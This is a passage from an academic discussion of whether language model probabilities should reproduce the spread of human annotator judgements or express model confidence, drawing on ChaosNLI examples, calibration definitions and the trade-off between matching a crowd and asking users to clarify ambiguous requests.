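Baan and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model's probabilities should express the spread of human judgements or the model's confidence that it is right. They show that common definitions of calibration leave the choice open. One such definition says that an event with a probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time, but the event could be an annotator choosing the label or the model being right.

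They prefer human variation partly because of how developers train classifiers. Training on labels finds a single set of parameters without representing the chance that those parameters are wrong. They suggest estimating that chance by training a separate component to predict errors, or by using methods that represent uncertainty about the parameters, such as comparing several trained models. A system built this way could forecast a 60/40 split for one item and give no forecast for another because it lacks the necessary knowledge.

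They make an exception for datasets whose guidelines prescribe one answer. By definition, answers in such datasets cannot legitimately vary, so calibrating a model to the label is safe.

The recommendation suits a classifier, whose only output is a distribution over labels. An instruction-tuned model can write both figures, for example that about 60% of readers would accept the statement and that it is not very sure of this estimate. By Wagner and Abend's argument, both belong in the model's written answer, and the probabilities of its answer letters need not equal either one.

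### One person and a crowd

Each ChaosNLI annotator was asked for one category per item, and the estimated human bound compares 100 of these answers with another 100. A model that falls short of the bound has therefore not failed at something that each person can do.

| On an item split 60/40 | Average total variation from the crowd |
|---|---|
| One person's label | 0.48 |
| Model that gives the majority label 97% | 0.37 |
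| Second group of 100 people | about 0.06 |

Comparing single answers gives a different impression, because a model that always gives the majority label agrees with a random person 60% of the time, while two random people agree 52% of the time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with one human annotator at a time. Agreement fell sharply on texts that divided people, and the models also disagreed more with each other on them. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the coding instructions. Some of the drop was unavoidable, because a single label cannot match every annotator's answer when the annotators chose different labels.

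People can also estimate how a crowd will split, which is closer to the task researchers set for models. Crowdworkers in the experiments by Meister and colleagues did this for survey and book questions, but participants did not do it in any of the pragmatic inference studies described above.

The reply is that a widely used model is in a different position from one person because, as Madaan and colleagues note, models now serve many users whose preferences may differ. Suppose 1,000 users send the same ambiguous request, and 600 mean one thing and 400 another. If each had a different human assistant, and the assistants' readings split the same way, about 520 users would get the reading they meant. A model that always takes the majority reading would interpret 600 requests correctly but misread the other 400, even if those users asked again.

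Varying its readings to match the split among users would make the model worse, because it would again be right for only about 520 of them. It would do better to recognize that the request has two common readings and ask which one the user means. To do that, the model needs information about the split, but its answers don't need to reproduce the split.

A model that replaces a panel of annotators has to reproduce the split in their judgements. If researchers substitute 100 sampled answers for 100 annotators, the model above will split about 97 to 3 where people would have split 60 to 40. Because the sampled answers stand in for a panel here, the distance between two panels is a fair standard for the model.

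### Whether a match is desirable

Whether a model should match people's judgements depends partly on what makes a reading correct. On the descriptive view, a sentence means what people take it to mean, so a reading shared by 40% of competent readers is part of the data. On the prescriptive view, some readings are mistakes even if many people share them. Nie and colleagues accept the prescriptive view for school tests, which check well-defined knowledge. They take the descriptive view of NLI because meaning depends on context and background knowledge.

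In one ChaosNLI item, the text is "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and the statement is "The woman is sewing". Of 100 people, 35 chose entailment, 31 neutral and 34 contradiction. Someone who works on a loom is weaving, so a prescriptivist would say that those who chose entailment were wrong. A descriptivist could reply that many people use "sewing" loosely for any work with thread. The shares cannot show whether people used the word loosely, did not know what a loom is, or guessed. A model with no information could also give each label a probability of one third and come within about 2 percentage points of this split.

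ChaosNLI itself combines the two views, because its annotators could disagree freely on the main items but received corrections on the test items.

A model that matches a crowd's judgements also reproduces its oversights. For example, it would accept the unsupported "said the report" 97% of the time, as ChaosNLI's annotators did. A researcher studying how people read would want this, but it would be a fault in a system that checks whether a summary adds anything to its source.

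Wagner and Abend point out that a model that matched Americans' views on the shape of the Earth would argue that it is flat in about one conversation in ten, possibly with complete confidence. They contrast this with a single reply stating that most people believe the Earth is round, that the evidence supports them, and that a minority disagrees. This reply informs the user of the split without presenting a false belief as true. The same approach suits ambiguous sentences, because a model can describe both readings in one reply.

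Even on the descriptive view, a crowd's overall shares may not describe any group within it. Baan and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that one set of votes can mix several populations. Suppose a crowd consists of two equal-sized groups, and 90% of one and 30% of the other accept a statement. The overall share is 60%, so a model that gives 60% matches the crowd exactly but is 30 points away from each group.
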